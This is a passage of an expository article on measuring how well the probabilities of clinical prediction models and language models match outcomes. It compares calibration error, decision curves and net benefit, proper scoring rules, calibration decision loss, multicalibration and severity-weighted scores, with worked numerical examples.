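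Adding noise before the decision makes the change gradual. Suppose the doctor adds a random amount between −10 and +10 percentage points to each stated probability and then compares the result with 50%. A patient at 49% now has a 45% chance of treatment, and a patient at 51% has a 55% chance. With the swapped model, 55% of decisions are wrong on average, instead of all of them. No other way of reading the noisy numbers would bring the error rate below 45%, so taking them at face value adds at most 10 percentage points to the error rate. Without the noise it added 100 points, since a doctor who read 49% as 51% and 51% as 49% would have made no errors.

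Gopalan and colleagues prove a general version. If the noise is uniform between −σ and σ, the loss that a better reading of the noisy numbers could avoid is at most a constant times

σ + smCE/σ.

More noise reduces the second term but increases the first, because the noise itself distorts the probabilities. Setting σ to the square root of the smooth calibration error balances the two, and the avoidable loss is then at most proportional to that square root. (Avoidable loss is also the basis of a separate measure, calibration decision loss.)

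The guarantee compares the doctor only with others who have the same noisy numbers, so it is weaker than it may sound. With the original model, the noise would raise the share of wrong decisions from zero to 45%. Patients with the same stated probability would also receive different treatment by chance, which few clinics would accept. If there are past cases with known outcomes, recalibration seems a better remedy. It adjusts the stated probabilities with a function fitted to those cases, and in the swapped clinic it would change 49% to nearly 100%.

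### Comparing a model's numbers with a known distribution

Researchers also use the earth mover's distance (often called the Wasserstein distance) to test whether a model's probabilities match a distribution known in advance. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick et al., 2024) compares the token probabilities of 12 chat models with the probabilities implied by counts in the prompt. When a prompt described a bag with 98 blue and 99 red marbles, GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, though the correct value was about 50%. On these colour problems, the models' average distance from the correct probabilities ranged from 0.30 to 0.55, while a rule that always puts 70% on the more common colour averaged 0.15.

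Training can reduce such distances. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models to produce random numbers from named distributions. The distance between the models' numbers and the requested distribution typically fell by a factor of two to four, even for kinds of distribution not in the training data. Baldelli and colleagues call this calibration but distinguish it from the calibration of uncertainty. A model that draws random numbers faithfully could still be wrong about half the diagnoses it gives a 90% probability.

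The same kind of comparison can test whether a model and its readers understand "likely" the same way. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed 94 people sentences in which a named speaker believes that something is, for example, unlikely, and asked what probability they thought the speaker had in mind. The sentences concerned private matters, such as whether the speaker's boss has two pets, so that the participants' own knowledge would not affect their answers. The 188 answers for each of 14 phrases served as the reference distribution for ten models.

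Mean answers differed from the whole group's by an average of 4.1 percentage points for Google's Gemini, 4.6 for GPT-4 and 8.9 for individual people. But comparing means misses differences in spread. If half the readers take "likely" to mean 60% and half take it to mean 80%, a model that always answers 70% has the right mean, yet the earth mover's distance between its answers and theirs is 10 percentage points. Belem and colleagues found that the models' answers clustered on fewer numbers than people's. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which gave the same number every time for some phrases, such as "highly unlikely".

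"Possible" is the most problematic word. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The average reading of "possible" was about 51% for the models and about 37% for people. People read it as either close to zero or close to 50%, so the human average may describe few of them.

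Most models also gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher probabilities than people did. If a model uses "unlikely" for those same probabilities in its answers, a patient would understand the risk to be smaller than the model's own number for it. It seems plausible that most of the models do use the word this way, because they were reasonably consistent when Petridis and colleagues asked for a word to describe a number and, separately, for the number that the word represents. A few models did no better than chance.

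The models' readings also depended on whether they took the statement to be true. Belem and colleagues repeated their test with general-knowledge statements, half of them false. The six models that agreed best with people assigned the same phrases probabilities that were on average 7.0 percentage points lower when the statement was false, and for "possible" the gap was 49.5 points. A model summarising a clinician's note might therefore make "possible infection" sound more or less likely, depending on whether infection fits its own assessment of the case.

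### Keeping each phrase with its outcome

None of these comparisons involves outcomes, so a perfect match between a model's reading of phrases and people's would show only that they use the words alike. Comparing the overall histogram of stated probabilities with that of outcomes doesn't test calibration either, because the histograms don't record which probability went with which outcome. Suppose that half of 100 patients are ill, and that a model states a 100% probability of illness for 50 patients and 0% for the other 50. Both histograms have half their mass at 0 and half at 1, so the earth mover's distance between them is zero. The distance is zero even if the model gives 100% to the well patients and 0% to the ill ones, in which case it is wrong about everyone and its exact ECE is 1.

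A mismatch between the histograms also does not show that a model is miscalibrated. Model A gave each of 1,000 patients a 10% probability of an emergency, and 100 of them had one, so it was perfectly calibrated. Its predictions form a single spike at 0.1, while the outcomes are all 0 or 1, and the earth mover's distance between the two histograms is 0.18. Calibration does require the histograms to have equal averages, but Gopalan and Hu call equal averages alone "a very weak calibration guarantee".

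Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, pair each phrase with its outcome and allow for the phrase's range of meanings. They applied this method to radiologists' language in 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from a Boston hospital. They treated the phrase in the X-ray report, such as "likely pneumonia", as the prediction and took the outcome from the more detailed CT scan. They then fitted a smooth curve (a beta distribution) to radiologists' survey answers about the probabilities they associate with each phrase. Each report counts partly in every probability bin that its phrase's curve covers.

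Counting readers' different interpretations of a phrase separately, instead of giving the phrase a single value, makes vague phrases score worse on expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose a radiologist uses only one phrase, which half of readers take as 60% and half as 80%, and the scan confirms 70% of the diagnoses. Each report counts as half a case at 60% and half a case at 80%. The gap is 0.10 at both values, so the ECE is 0.10. If the phrase had a single value of 70%, the ECE would be zero. The higher figure seems fair because no frequency could match what both groups of readers understood.

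The radiologists were generally underconfident about common findings such as atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and overconfident about more ambiguous ones such as infection. These results depend on the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, the language model that extracted the findings and phrases from the reports, which was somewhat less accurate on the CT reports.

Wang and colleagues also used optimal transport, the mathematics behind the earth mover's distance, to suggest better wording. Their method looks for the phrase substitutions that most reduce calibration error. For oedema (excess fluid), it recommended replacing "present" or "likely" with "may". No one has tested whether radiologists would accept such advice or could follow it.

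The same paper tested three leading models of 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which expressed their confidence either as a probability or by choosing one of 12 phrases. For this comparison, each phrase counted as its mean probability. GPT-4o's ECE on science questions was 0.18 with numbers and 0.07 with phrases. On questions about common misconceptions, it was 0.52 with numbers and 0.22 with phrases. Phrases also gave a lower error for the other two models on both sets of questions. However, the probabilities attached to the phrases came from GPT-4o, and they produced better calibration than probabilities from a survey of people. Patients interpret the phrases as people do rather than as GPT-4o does, so they may not benefit from the lower error.

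## Scores that include the costs of decisions

A gap of ten percentage points between stated probability and observed frequency adds the same amount to the calibration error wherever it occurs on the probability scale. For a patient, the gap matters only if it puts the probability on the wrong side of the decision threshold, and the harm then depends on whether the mistake is a missed emergency or a needless referral. Several scores take these harms into account.

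Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed net benefit, which has become the most common measure of this kind in clinical research. It is the share of patients whom a model refers correctly, minus a penalty for those it refers needlessly:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t).

TP is the number of true positives (emergencies referred), FP the number of false positives (needless referrals), N the number of patients and t the decision threshold. The fraction t/(1 − t) is the threshold written as odds, and it equals the harm of a needless referral divided by the harm of a missed emergency. At a threshold of 1/11, the fraction is 1/10, so ten needless referrals cancel the gain from finding one emergency.

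Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients need emergency care, and doctors can follow one of two models, D and E, or ignore both.

| Strategy | Emergencies found | Needless referrals | Net benefit at 1/11 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow model D | 48 | 150 | 0.048 − 0.015 = 0.033 | 84.8% |
| Follow model E | 30 | 20 | 0.030 − 0.002 = 0.028 | 96.0% |
| Refer everyone | 50 | 950 | 0.050 − 0.095 = −0.045 | 5.0% |
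| Refer nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |

D's net benefit of 0.033 is equivalent to finding 33 emergencies per 1,000 patients with no needless referrals. This is 0.005 higher than E's net benefit, which is equivalent to finding five more emergencies per 1,000 patients. If a needless referral counts as 1 and a missed emergency as 10, the errors total 170 for D, 220 for E, 500 for referring nobody and 950 for referring everyone. Net benefit ranks the four options in the same order.

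Accuracy gives a different order because it counts both kinds of error equally. The F1 score, which combines the share of referrals that were right with the share of emergencies found, is also higher for E, at 0.60 against 0.39. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) shows the same problem in a cancer detection scenario. A missed cancer can be fatal, but F1 was highest for a test with fewer false alarms. Net benefit was highest for the test that found the most cancers.

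Where doctors already refer everyone, a model is useful for the referrals it avoids. For such cases, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, recommend expressing net benefit as interventions avoided. Compared with referring everyone, D avoids 800 needless referrals per 1,000 patients but misses two emergencies, which together count as 20 referrals, so the net figure is 780 referrals avoided.

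### Decision curves

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. The threshold determines which patients the model refers and how heavily each needless referral counts, so drawing the curves for D and E requires their stated probabilities. Suppose both models are perfectly calibrated. D's stated probability is 24.2% for the 198 patients it refers at a threshold of 1/11 and 0.25% for the other 802. E's is 60% for 50 patients and 2.1% for the other 950.

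D's curve is higher at thresholds from 0.25% to about 12%, and E's is higher from there to 60%. Below 0.25% and above 60%, the models lead to the same decisions. D is therefore the better choice if a missed emergency is more than about seven times as bad as a needless referral. Both models have zero calibration error, so that measure doesn't distinguish them. D has the higher AUROC (0.90 against 0.79), but at a threshold of 30% it would refer nobody, while E would still find 30 emergencies.

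Miscalibration lowers net benefit at any threshold where it makes decisions worse. Vickers and colleagues give the example of dividing every stated probability by ten, which leaves AUROC unchanged but turns a 40% risk of cancer into 4%. If D's probabilities were divided by ten, its 24.2% would become 2.4%, so it would refer nobody at a threshold of 1/11 and its net benefit would fall from 0.033 to zero.

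A clearly miscalibrated model can still be useful. ADNEX estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examined its results for 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour, 23% more than ADNEX had predicted. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, ADNEX selected 414 of the women with a malignant tumour and 164 of the others for advanced surgery. This gives a net benefit of 0.443, compared with 0.428 if every woman had received advanced surgery. The difference is equivalent to avoiding about 13 unnecessary advanced operations per 100 women, after allowing for the 20 cancers that ADNEX missed.

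### Proper scoring rules as averages over thresholds

The Brier score gives D and E one number each, although the better model depends on the threshold. A result by the statistician Mark Schervish explains what that number contains. Take a doctor with threshold t, and let a false alarm cost t and a missed case cost 1 − t, so that the costs add up to 1. If the model states p, the doctor's loss L_t(p, y) is

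- t if p ≥ t and the patient is well (y = 0),
- 1 − t if p < t and the patient is ill (y = 1),
- 0 if the decision is right.

Schervish showed that every proper scoring rule is a weighted sum of these losses over all thresholds:

S(p, y) = ∫₀¹ L_t(p, y) × w(t) dt,

apart from terms that do not depend on the stated probability. Scoring rules differ only in their weights w(t). With w(t) = 2 at every threshold, an ill patient contributes the integral of 2(1 − t) from p to 1, which is (1 − p)². A well patient contributes the integral of 2t from 0 to p, which is p². These are the two cases of the Brier score, so the Brier score weights all thresholds equally.

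The Brier score gives thresholds below 10%, where many screening decisions lie, only a tenth of the weight. Their share rises to 19% if the cost of a missed case is fixed at 1, as in net benefit. E has the better Brier score, 0.032 against 0.038 for D, because its advantage between 12% and 60% outweighs D's advantage at lower thresholds. A doctor with a threshold of 1/11 who relied on the Brier score would therefore choose the wrong model.

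Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, found that the Brier score gave inappropriate rankings in all four clinical scenarios they examined. One scenario compared an accurate yes-or-no test with a moderately predictive model, and another compared two models that were miscalibrated in opposite directions. The Brier score is still a sound measure of how close probabilities come to outcomes, but it can rank the wrong model first for a particular decision because it puts most of its weight on thresholds that nobody making that decision would use.

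The log score is −ln p for an ill patient and −ln(1 − p) for a well one. It weights each decision threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), which is largest near 0 and 1. D does better, with a log score of 0.124 against 0.131 for E (lower is better). But the score gives thresholds between 0.01% and 0.1% about as much weight as thresholds between 1% and 10%. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) consider the full range of thresholds too broad to be clinically useful.

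### Averaging over a chosen range of prevalence

Flores and colleagues propose an adjusted log score that covers only a range chosen by the evaluator. The cost ratio stays fixed, and the prevalence varies between a lower limit a and an upper limit b. For each prevalence π in that range, the evaluator reweights the test cases to match it, adjusts the stated probabilities accordingly and calculates net benefit. The score is the average

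1/(ℓ(b) − ℓ(a)) × ∫ NB(π) dℓ(π), where ℓ(π) = ln(π/(1 − π)),

taken from a to b. Averaging over log odds keeps the higher prevalences from dominating. In a range from 1% to 10%, the part below about 3.2% counts as much as the part above it.

The evaluator does not have to compute the integral. Flores and colleagues prove that the average equals a log score with the adjusted probabilities clipped to a limited range, so that one extreme number can't dominate the result. (Their version of net benefit rewards correct decisions not to refer instead of penalising needless referrals, which adds the same amount to every model's score.)

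For D and E, with the threshold still at 1/11, the results are as follows.

| Prevalence of emergencies | Net benefit of D | Net benefit of E |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| 5% | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| 10% | 0.082 | 0.058 |
| Average from 1% to 10% | 0.024 | 0.022 |

D is slightly better on average, but E is better when fewer than about 3.7% of patients have an emergency. An evaluator who expected a prevalence between 0.5% and 3% would therefore choose E, even though D has the higher net benefit at the test's 5% prevalence. This matters for a chatbot tested on hospital cases, because emergencies are probably rarer among its ordinary users.

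The calculation assumes that only the frequency of emergencies changes between settings, and that patients with an emergency look the same everywhere, as do patients without one. That is doubtful if people describe their symptoms to a chatbot earlier in an illness than they would to a hospital. The score also doesn't account for uncertainty about costs. It could average over costs as well, but Flores and colleagues report that the resulting formulas are hard to interpret and slow to compute.

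One advantage of these scores is that they measure poor calibration and poor discrimination in the same unit. Flores and colleagues used this approach to assess predictions of death in hospital from APACHE IV, a severity score for intensive care. AUROC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients. But the predictions were badly miscalibrated for African American patients, while miscalibration had almost no effect on the score for Caucasian patients. The public data included too few African American patients to generalise from this result, but it shows how relying on AUROC alone could hide the loss from miscalibration.

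### The most that trust in the numbers can cost

A developer whose model serves many people doesn't know all their costs. Hu and Wu proposed a measure for this situation in 2024, calibration decision loss (CDL). As Gopalan and Hu explain it, a decision task consists of a set of actions and a payoff between 0 and 1 for each combination of action and outcome. One person takes the stated probabilities at face value. Another uses recalibrated ones, in which the observed frequency replaces each stated probability. CDL is the largest difference between their average payoffs in any task:

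CDL = max over tasks of (average payoff with recalibrated numbers − average payoff with stated numbers).

For example, the model in the previous section stated 8% for 500 patients, including all 90 emergencies, and 10% for the other 500. At a threshold of 1/11, a doctor who trusts it refers only the 500 patients without emergencies, for a net benefit of −0.050. The recalibrated numbers are 18% and 0%, so a doctor who uses them refers the group with all the emergencies, for a net benefit of 0.049. Trusting the model therefore lowers net benefit by 0.099 per patient. CDL is at least that large, since some other task might have a larger loss.

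ADNEX gives a real example for a single decision. When a missed cancer was counted as nine times as bad as an unnecessary advanced operation, the cut-off with the least total harm was 6%, although the correct threshold for that weighting is 10%. This fits the model's tendency to underestimate risk. Calculated from the figures Van Calster and colleagues report, the extra harm from using 10% instead of 6% was equivalent to three or four unnecessary operations per 100 women. That estimate is somewhat too high, because the 6% cut-off was chosen using data from the same women.

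CDL is related to the exact ECE by

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

Gopalan and Hu show with two examples that the loss can come close to either limit. In the first, a model gives every patient a 50% probability of illness and 55% are ill, so the ECE is 0.05. If a right decision scores 1 and a wrong one 0, a doctor who treats only patients with a stated probability above 50% treats nobody and is right 45% of the time. Treating everyone would be right 55% of the time, so the loss is 0.10. In the second, the stated probabilities are spread evenly between 5% and 100%, and each is five points too high. The ECE is again 0.05, but CDL is less than 0.003. At any threshold, few patients have a stated probability close enough to it for the error to change the decision, and for those patients the choice makes little difference.

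Language models are closer to the first example, because they state few different values. If a common value such as 10% lies just on the wrong side of a threshold, the same mistake affects every patient given that value.

CDL is zero for any calibrated model, even an uninformative one such as model A, which gave every patient 10%. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports that no finite number of cases is enough to estimate CDL even roughly without further assumptions. Estimating it should be easier for language models, because they repeat the same few probabilities.

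For other models, the loss becomes possible to estimate if the recalibration has to preserve the order of the stated probabilities. Requiring the recalibration to be gradual does not help, although gradual weights make smooth calibration error easy to estimate. The order-preserving measure misses ranking errors. In the example with 8% and 10%, no order-preserving change can refer the first group without also referring the second. The best remaining option is to refer nobody, so the measured loss at 1/11 falls from 0.099 to 0.050.

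Common recalibration methods preserve the order of the stated probabilities. One of them, the Pool Adjacent Violators algorithm, merges neighbouring stated values until the observed frequencies rise with the stated probabilities. Gopalan and colleagues prove that its output performs nearly as well as the best order-preserving recalibration under every bounded proper scoring rule at once. A developer can therefore recalibrate a model this way without knowing its users' costs.

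### What clinical methodologists recommend

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures by two criteria. A measure should be proper, and it should either describe statistical performance alone or take full account of the costs of errors. Seventeen measures met both criteria, and only F1 met neither. Accuracy and the other measures that count right and wrong classifications are improper at any threshold other than 50% or the prevalence, which means a model with wrong probabilities can score better than one with correct probabilities.

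When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated the ADNEX model, every strictly proper measure improved, but accuracy and F1 became markedly worse. Recalibration raised the stated risks and so put more women above the 10% threshold, which meant fewer missed cancers and more false alarms. The chosen costs justified this trade, but it lowered accuracy and F1.

The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), recommends reporting four things:

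- AUROC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the stated probabilities for patients with and without the condition

The list does not include ECE, which depends on how predictions are grouped. Van Calster and colleagues reject the argument that good discrimination and calibration are enough to show that a model is ready to support decisions. Recent reporting guidelines such as TRIPOD+AI also recommend or at least mention decision curves or net benefit, according to *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026).

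The guidance concerns models that estimate event probabilities, so it applies directly to a language model that states a 10% chance of an emergency. If the model instead states its confidence in an answer, an evaluator would first have to define a decision, such as whether to rely on the answer or consult a doctor, and specify how bad each mistake would be.

### When the costs are disputed or unknown

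The main objection to these scores is that nobody knows the costs. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the cost ratio as typically subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* calls the costs impossible to measure in most applications. When researchers discussed ADNEX with clinicians from several countries, the thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%. A clinician with a 5% threshold accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations for each cancer treated, compared with 1.5 at 40%.

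Vickers and colleagues reply that nobody can use a model without a threshold. If no one can say whether a 40% risk of cancer is high or low, the number can't guide a decision, and there is no point in scoring decisions based on it. Scores without explicit costs still make assumptions about them, since accuracy treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad and the Brier score averages over cost ratios that no clinician would accept.

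The objection is valid against reporting net benefit at a single threshold, but a decision curve largely answers it by showing whether disagreement about the threshold would change which option is best. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than operating on everyone or on nobody at every threshold from 5% to 40%, so clinicians who preferred different thresholds in that range could still agree to use it. D and E are harder to choose between because their curves cross at 12%. If reasonable thresholds lie on both sides of 12%, someone has to decide whose costs to use when choosing between them.

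Another approach is to limit the risk instead of weighting each error by its harm, for example by requiring that at most 5% of the patients told to stay at home have an emergency. If a model is calibrated, sending home only patients with a stated probability of an emergency below 5% meets this limit. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tested the idea on content moderation, safety checks and document filtering, using models that return a probability for a decision instead of writing text. The ECE of one model, Jev, ranged from 0.034 on one dataset to 0.290 on another. Simple ways of choosing the cut-off, such as assuming that the model's probabilities were calibrated, exceeded the limit in roughly half of the settings. A method that accepted a cut-off only if it passed a statistical test on separate cases exceeded the limit in 7.8%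 of settings.

Such a limit restricts only the average risk, which can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a calibrated model gives 900 patients a 0% risk of an emergency and 100 patients a 40% risk. Sending everyone home satisfies the 5% limit, because only 40 of the 1,000 have an emergency, but few doctors would send home a patient with a 40% risk. Choosing 5% rather than 1% is also an implicit judgement about costs.

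The choice of score depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

| Question | Score | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do stated probabilities match observed frequencies? | Calibration plot, with ECE as a summary | Whether the gaps change any decision |
| Do patients with the condition get higher probabilities? | AUROC | Whether the probabilities are right |
| How close are the probabilities to the outcomes overall? | Brier score or log score | Which model is best at the threshold in use |
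| Is the model better than referring everyone or nobody, at agreed costs? | Net benefit at one threshold | What happens at other costs |
| Does the best choice depend on disputed costs? | Decision curve | Which model to use if the curves cross |
| Which model is better if the prevalence is uncertain? | Adjusted log score | What happens at other costs |
| How much could anyone lose by trusting the numbers? | Calibration decision loss | Whether the numbers are informative |

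## How a low calibration error can hide harmful errors

### The average risk for everyone

The easiest way to get a calibration error of zero is to give every patient the average risk, as model A did by stating 10% for everyone. Flores and colleagues call such a prediction a "climatological forecast", a term from weather forecasting. At any decision threshold, a doctor who follows such a forecast refers everyone or nobody, which the doctor could do without a model.

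Calibration therefore doesn't determine a single correct probability for a patient. Model C is also calibrated, but it outputs 40% for 200 of the patients for whom model A outputs 10%. Gopalan and Hu explain that two such forecasts don't contradict each other, because each is an average over a different set of cases.

Answer confidence has the same weakness. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can push its ECE towards zero by always stating its overall accuracy. Doing so would have lowered the average ECE of all six models tested in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave each model 100 exam questions in each of 20 medical specialties, calculated ECE within each specialty and averaged the results. GPT-5, for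 example, was right 91.1% of the time and had an average ECE of 0.063. If it had stated 91% for every answer, its ECE in each specialty would have been the difference between 91% and its accuracy there. Those accuracies had a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points, so the average difference would have been at most about 0.043.

Some models express nearly constant confidence, whether their answers are right or wrong. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, GPT-4o's confidence in its right and wrong answers differed by at most 5.4%.

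The remedy is to compare the model with the constant forecast on a proper scoring rule. If a share q of answers is right, always stating q gives a Brier score of q(1 − q), which is 0.081 for GPT-5's accuracy. A model whose Brier score is no lower than that would do at least as well by stating its average accuracy every time. AUROC also exposes the constant forecast, which always scores 0.5. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense blur the distinction between calibration and discrimination when they argue for calibration. They prefer a calibrated model to an equally accurate uncalibrated one because it flags its errors, but flagging errors requires discrimination, which a model that always states 90% lacks even if it is calibrated.

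### Errors near the decision threshold

Suppose again that a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless referral, so the referral threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. Models X and Y each assess 1,000 patients and are calibrated for 800 of them. For the other 200, both understate the risk by ten percentage points.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability for 200 patients | 4% | 80% |
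| Actual risk | 14% | 90% |
| ECE | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Decision at a 9% threshold | Stay at home | Go to hospital |
| Best decision | Go to hospital | Go to hospital |
| Added cost, in needless referrals | 108 | 0 |

Keeping model X's 200 patients at home misses 28 emergencies, a loss of 280 units. Referring all of them would have led to a loss of 172 units, one for each patient who didn't need to go, so model X's error adds 108 units. Model Y's error adds none, because 80% and 90% lead to the same decision.

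When a stated probability and the actual risk r are on opposite sides of the threshold t, the added cost per patient is

(c_FN + c_FP) × |r − t|,

which for model X is 11 × (0.14 − 0.091), or 0.54. The stated probability doesn't appear in the formula. If model X had stated 8% instead of 4%, its ECE would have fallen to 0.012 and the harm would have been the same.

*Beyond ECE* (2026) proposes a measure of the risk that a model is overconfident. But knowing the direction of the error wouldn't be enough here, since X and Y err in the same direction.

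Net benefit at the threshold would distinguish the two models. An evaluator can also check calibration only where it affects the decision. Flores and colleagues note that a model supports the best decisions at a threshold if the actual risk is always on the same side of the threshold as the stated probability. Model Y could pass this test despite its error.

The evaluator has to check each stated value separately. Suppose that model X correctly states 1% for another 500 patients. The average risk among the 700 patients below the threshold is 4.7%, which looks safe, although 200 of them have a risk of 14%. If the threshold or the prevalence may vary, the model needs to be calibrated over a wider range.

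### Errors in subgroups

A calibrated model can still be badly wrong about a recognisable group of patients. Suppose a model states 8% for 1,000 patients and 80 of them have an emergency. Its ECE is zero, and at a referral threshold of 9% everyone stays at home. But 100 of these patients take drugs that suppress the immune system, and 26 of the 100 have an emergency, compared with 54 of the other 900. Referring the 100 would have meant 74 needless referrals instead of 26 missed emergencies, a saving of 186 units. Ordinary recalibration can't help, because it gives the same correction to everyone with the same stated probability, and 8% is already right on average.

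Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. Among the members of each group who receive a probability v, a fraction v must have the event. The groups may overlap, so one patient can count as a woman, as someone over 65 and as someone with a suppressed immune system. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced the idea as a protection against discrimination. It proves that a multicalibrated model exists for any collection of large groups, and that the model need be only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups. In the example, such a model could state 26% for the 100 patients and 6% for the rest. Multicalibration also rules out giving everyone the average probability when the groups differ in risk.

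*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures the error as the largest value, over all groups g, of

Σ_v (share of all patients who are in g and receive v) × |v − observed frequency among them|.

The 100 patients contribute 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018, and the other 900 contribute the same amount (0.9 × 0.02), although the estimated risk is wrong by 18 percentage points for the first group and two for the second. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore also reports the highest ECE within any single group, which here is 0.18. This maximum can overstate the problem, because with many small groups, one will probably have a large gap by chance.

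Multicalibration also needs more data. The number of cases needed to build a model with an ordinary calibration error of at most ε is proportional to 1/ε², since estimating the average risk is enough. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that multicalibration generally requires a number proportional to 1/ε³, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about eight times as many cases instead of four. With a small, fixed set of groups, the number is again proportional to 1/ε², but k overlapping groups can divide patients into as many as 2ᵏ combinations. Ten groups can produce 1,024, many of them with few patients or none.

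For language models, the groups can be kinds of questions as well as kinds of people. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of making predicted reliability trustworthy for medical questions. Even medical questions may be too broad a group, since Boie and colleagues found that average ECE ranged from 0.041 to 0.141 across specialties.

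Overconfidence can also be confined to one kind of case. The model in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) was mildly underconfident overall. In most conditions it was always right, with an average confidence between 75% and 85%. But when signs of moderate Alzheimer-type disease came with conflicting information, it was right in only four of nine trials, with an average confidence of 72.8%. This is weak evidence, because a model that was right 73% of the time would get four or fewer of nine independent trials right about 7% of the time, and this was the worst of several conditions.

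In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) added one sentence about the patient's sexual orientation or religion to 2,364 medical exam questions and tested nine models. When the sentence identified the patient as homosexual, the Brier score worsened for all nine, by 3% to 32%. Some of this is due to lower accuracy, which also raises the Brier score. But confidence did not always fall with accuracy. The clearest case is GPT-4.1-mini, whose accuracy fell by 3.05 percentage points while its confidence fell by only 0.13. Testoni and Calixto measured confidence by the agreement among ten sampled answers, so stated confidence might change differently. The effect would barely change a score averaged over a whole test if few of the questions mentioned sexual orientation.

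An evaluator who doesn't know which groups to check can search for them. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) take the difference between outcome and stated confidence for each question and average it over similar questions. A small neural network learns which questions to treat as similar, to make these averages as far from zero as possible. A penalty stops it from isolating single questions, where the difference would be mostly chance. They first tried the method on artificial data with three clusters, one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated. The pooled reliability diagram looked almost perfect, but the method's estimated calibration errors had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones.

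Tests of twelve language models on four real benchmarks showed hidden regions of over- and underconfidence in many cases, though some models had much the same bias everywhere. Correcting confidence region by region helped most where the differences between regions were large. The method needs enough marked answers in each region, so it would probably miss a rare but dangerous kind of question.

### Errors that differ in severity

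ECE treats each answer as either right or wrong, so recommending a fatal dose counts the same as misnaming a physical sign. Using a single ratio to weight missed emergencies against false alarms only partly solves this, because every missed emergency still gets the same weight, whether it is a broken wrist or a ruptured artery.

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2025), in *MedBayes-Lite*, propose a severity-weighted version of ECE called the Clinical Uncertainty Score:

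CUS = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |p̄_b − ȳ_b| × w_b.

The weight w_b reflects the clinical severity of the questions in bin b. Questions get weights from 1 for routine matters to 3 for medication, diagnosis, treatment and acute illness. Across 739 combinations of model, method and question category, the score correlated at about 0.88 with the rate of confident errors on high-severity questions. Part of that correlation arises because the same weights determine which questions count as high-severity.

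The weights come from keywords, which Hossain and colleagues describe as heuristic. A question containing "most likely" counts as diagnosis and gets the top weight, even if it concerns a harmless rash. Weighting also doesn't stop errors from cancelling. Suppose a model states 90% for a set of answers, half of them about doses and half routine. If it is right on 80% of the dose answers and all of the routine ones, its overall accuracy is 90%, so the gap in that bin is zero whatever the weight.

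Weighting errors by severity can greatly change the share of questions a model seems fit to answer. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) calculated the largest share of medical image questions that a system could answer while keeping its error rate at or below 20%. Weighting questions 1, 3 or 9 for low, moderate or high potential for harm roughly halved that share on one dataset and slightly raised it on another. The weights hardly changed the ranking of the confidence methods, so ignoring severity may matter less for choosing a method than for deciding how far to rely on it.

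Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) grade harm directly in *First, do NOHARM*. Their benchmark has 100 cases based on written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9. A rating of 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a rating of 1 means that taking it could. An error counts as severe only if all three agreed.

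Twenty language models and four clinical search-based systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. The strict automatic grader often counted an action as omitted if the model only implied it. The figures measure the harm that could result if a doctor followed the advice as a complete plan, not actual injuries.

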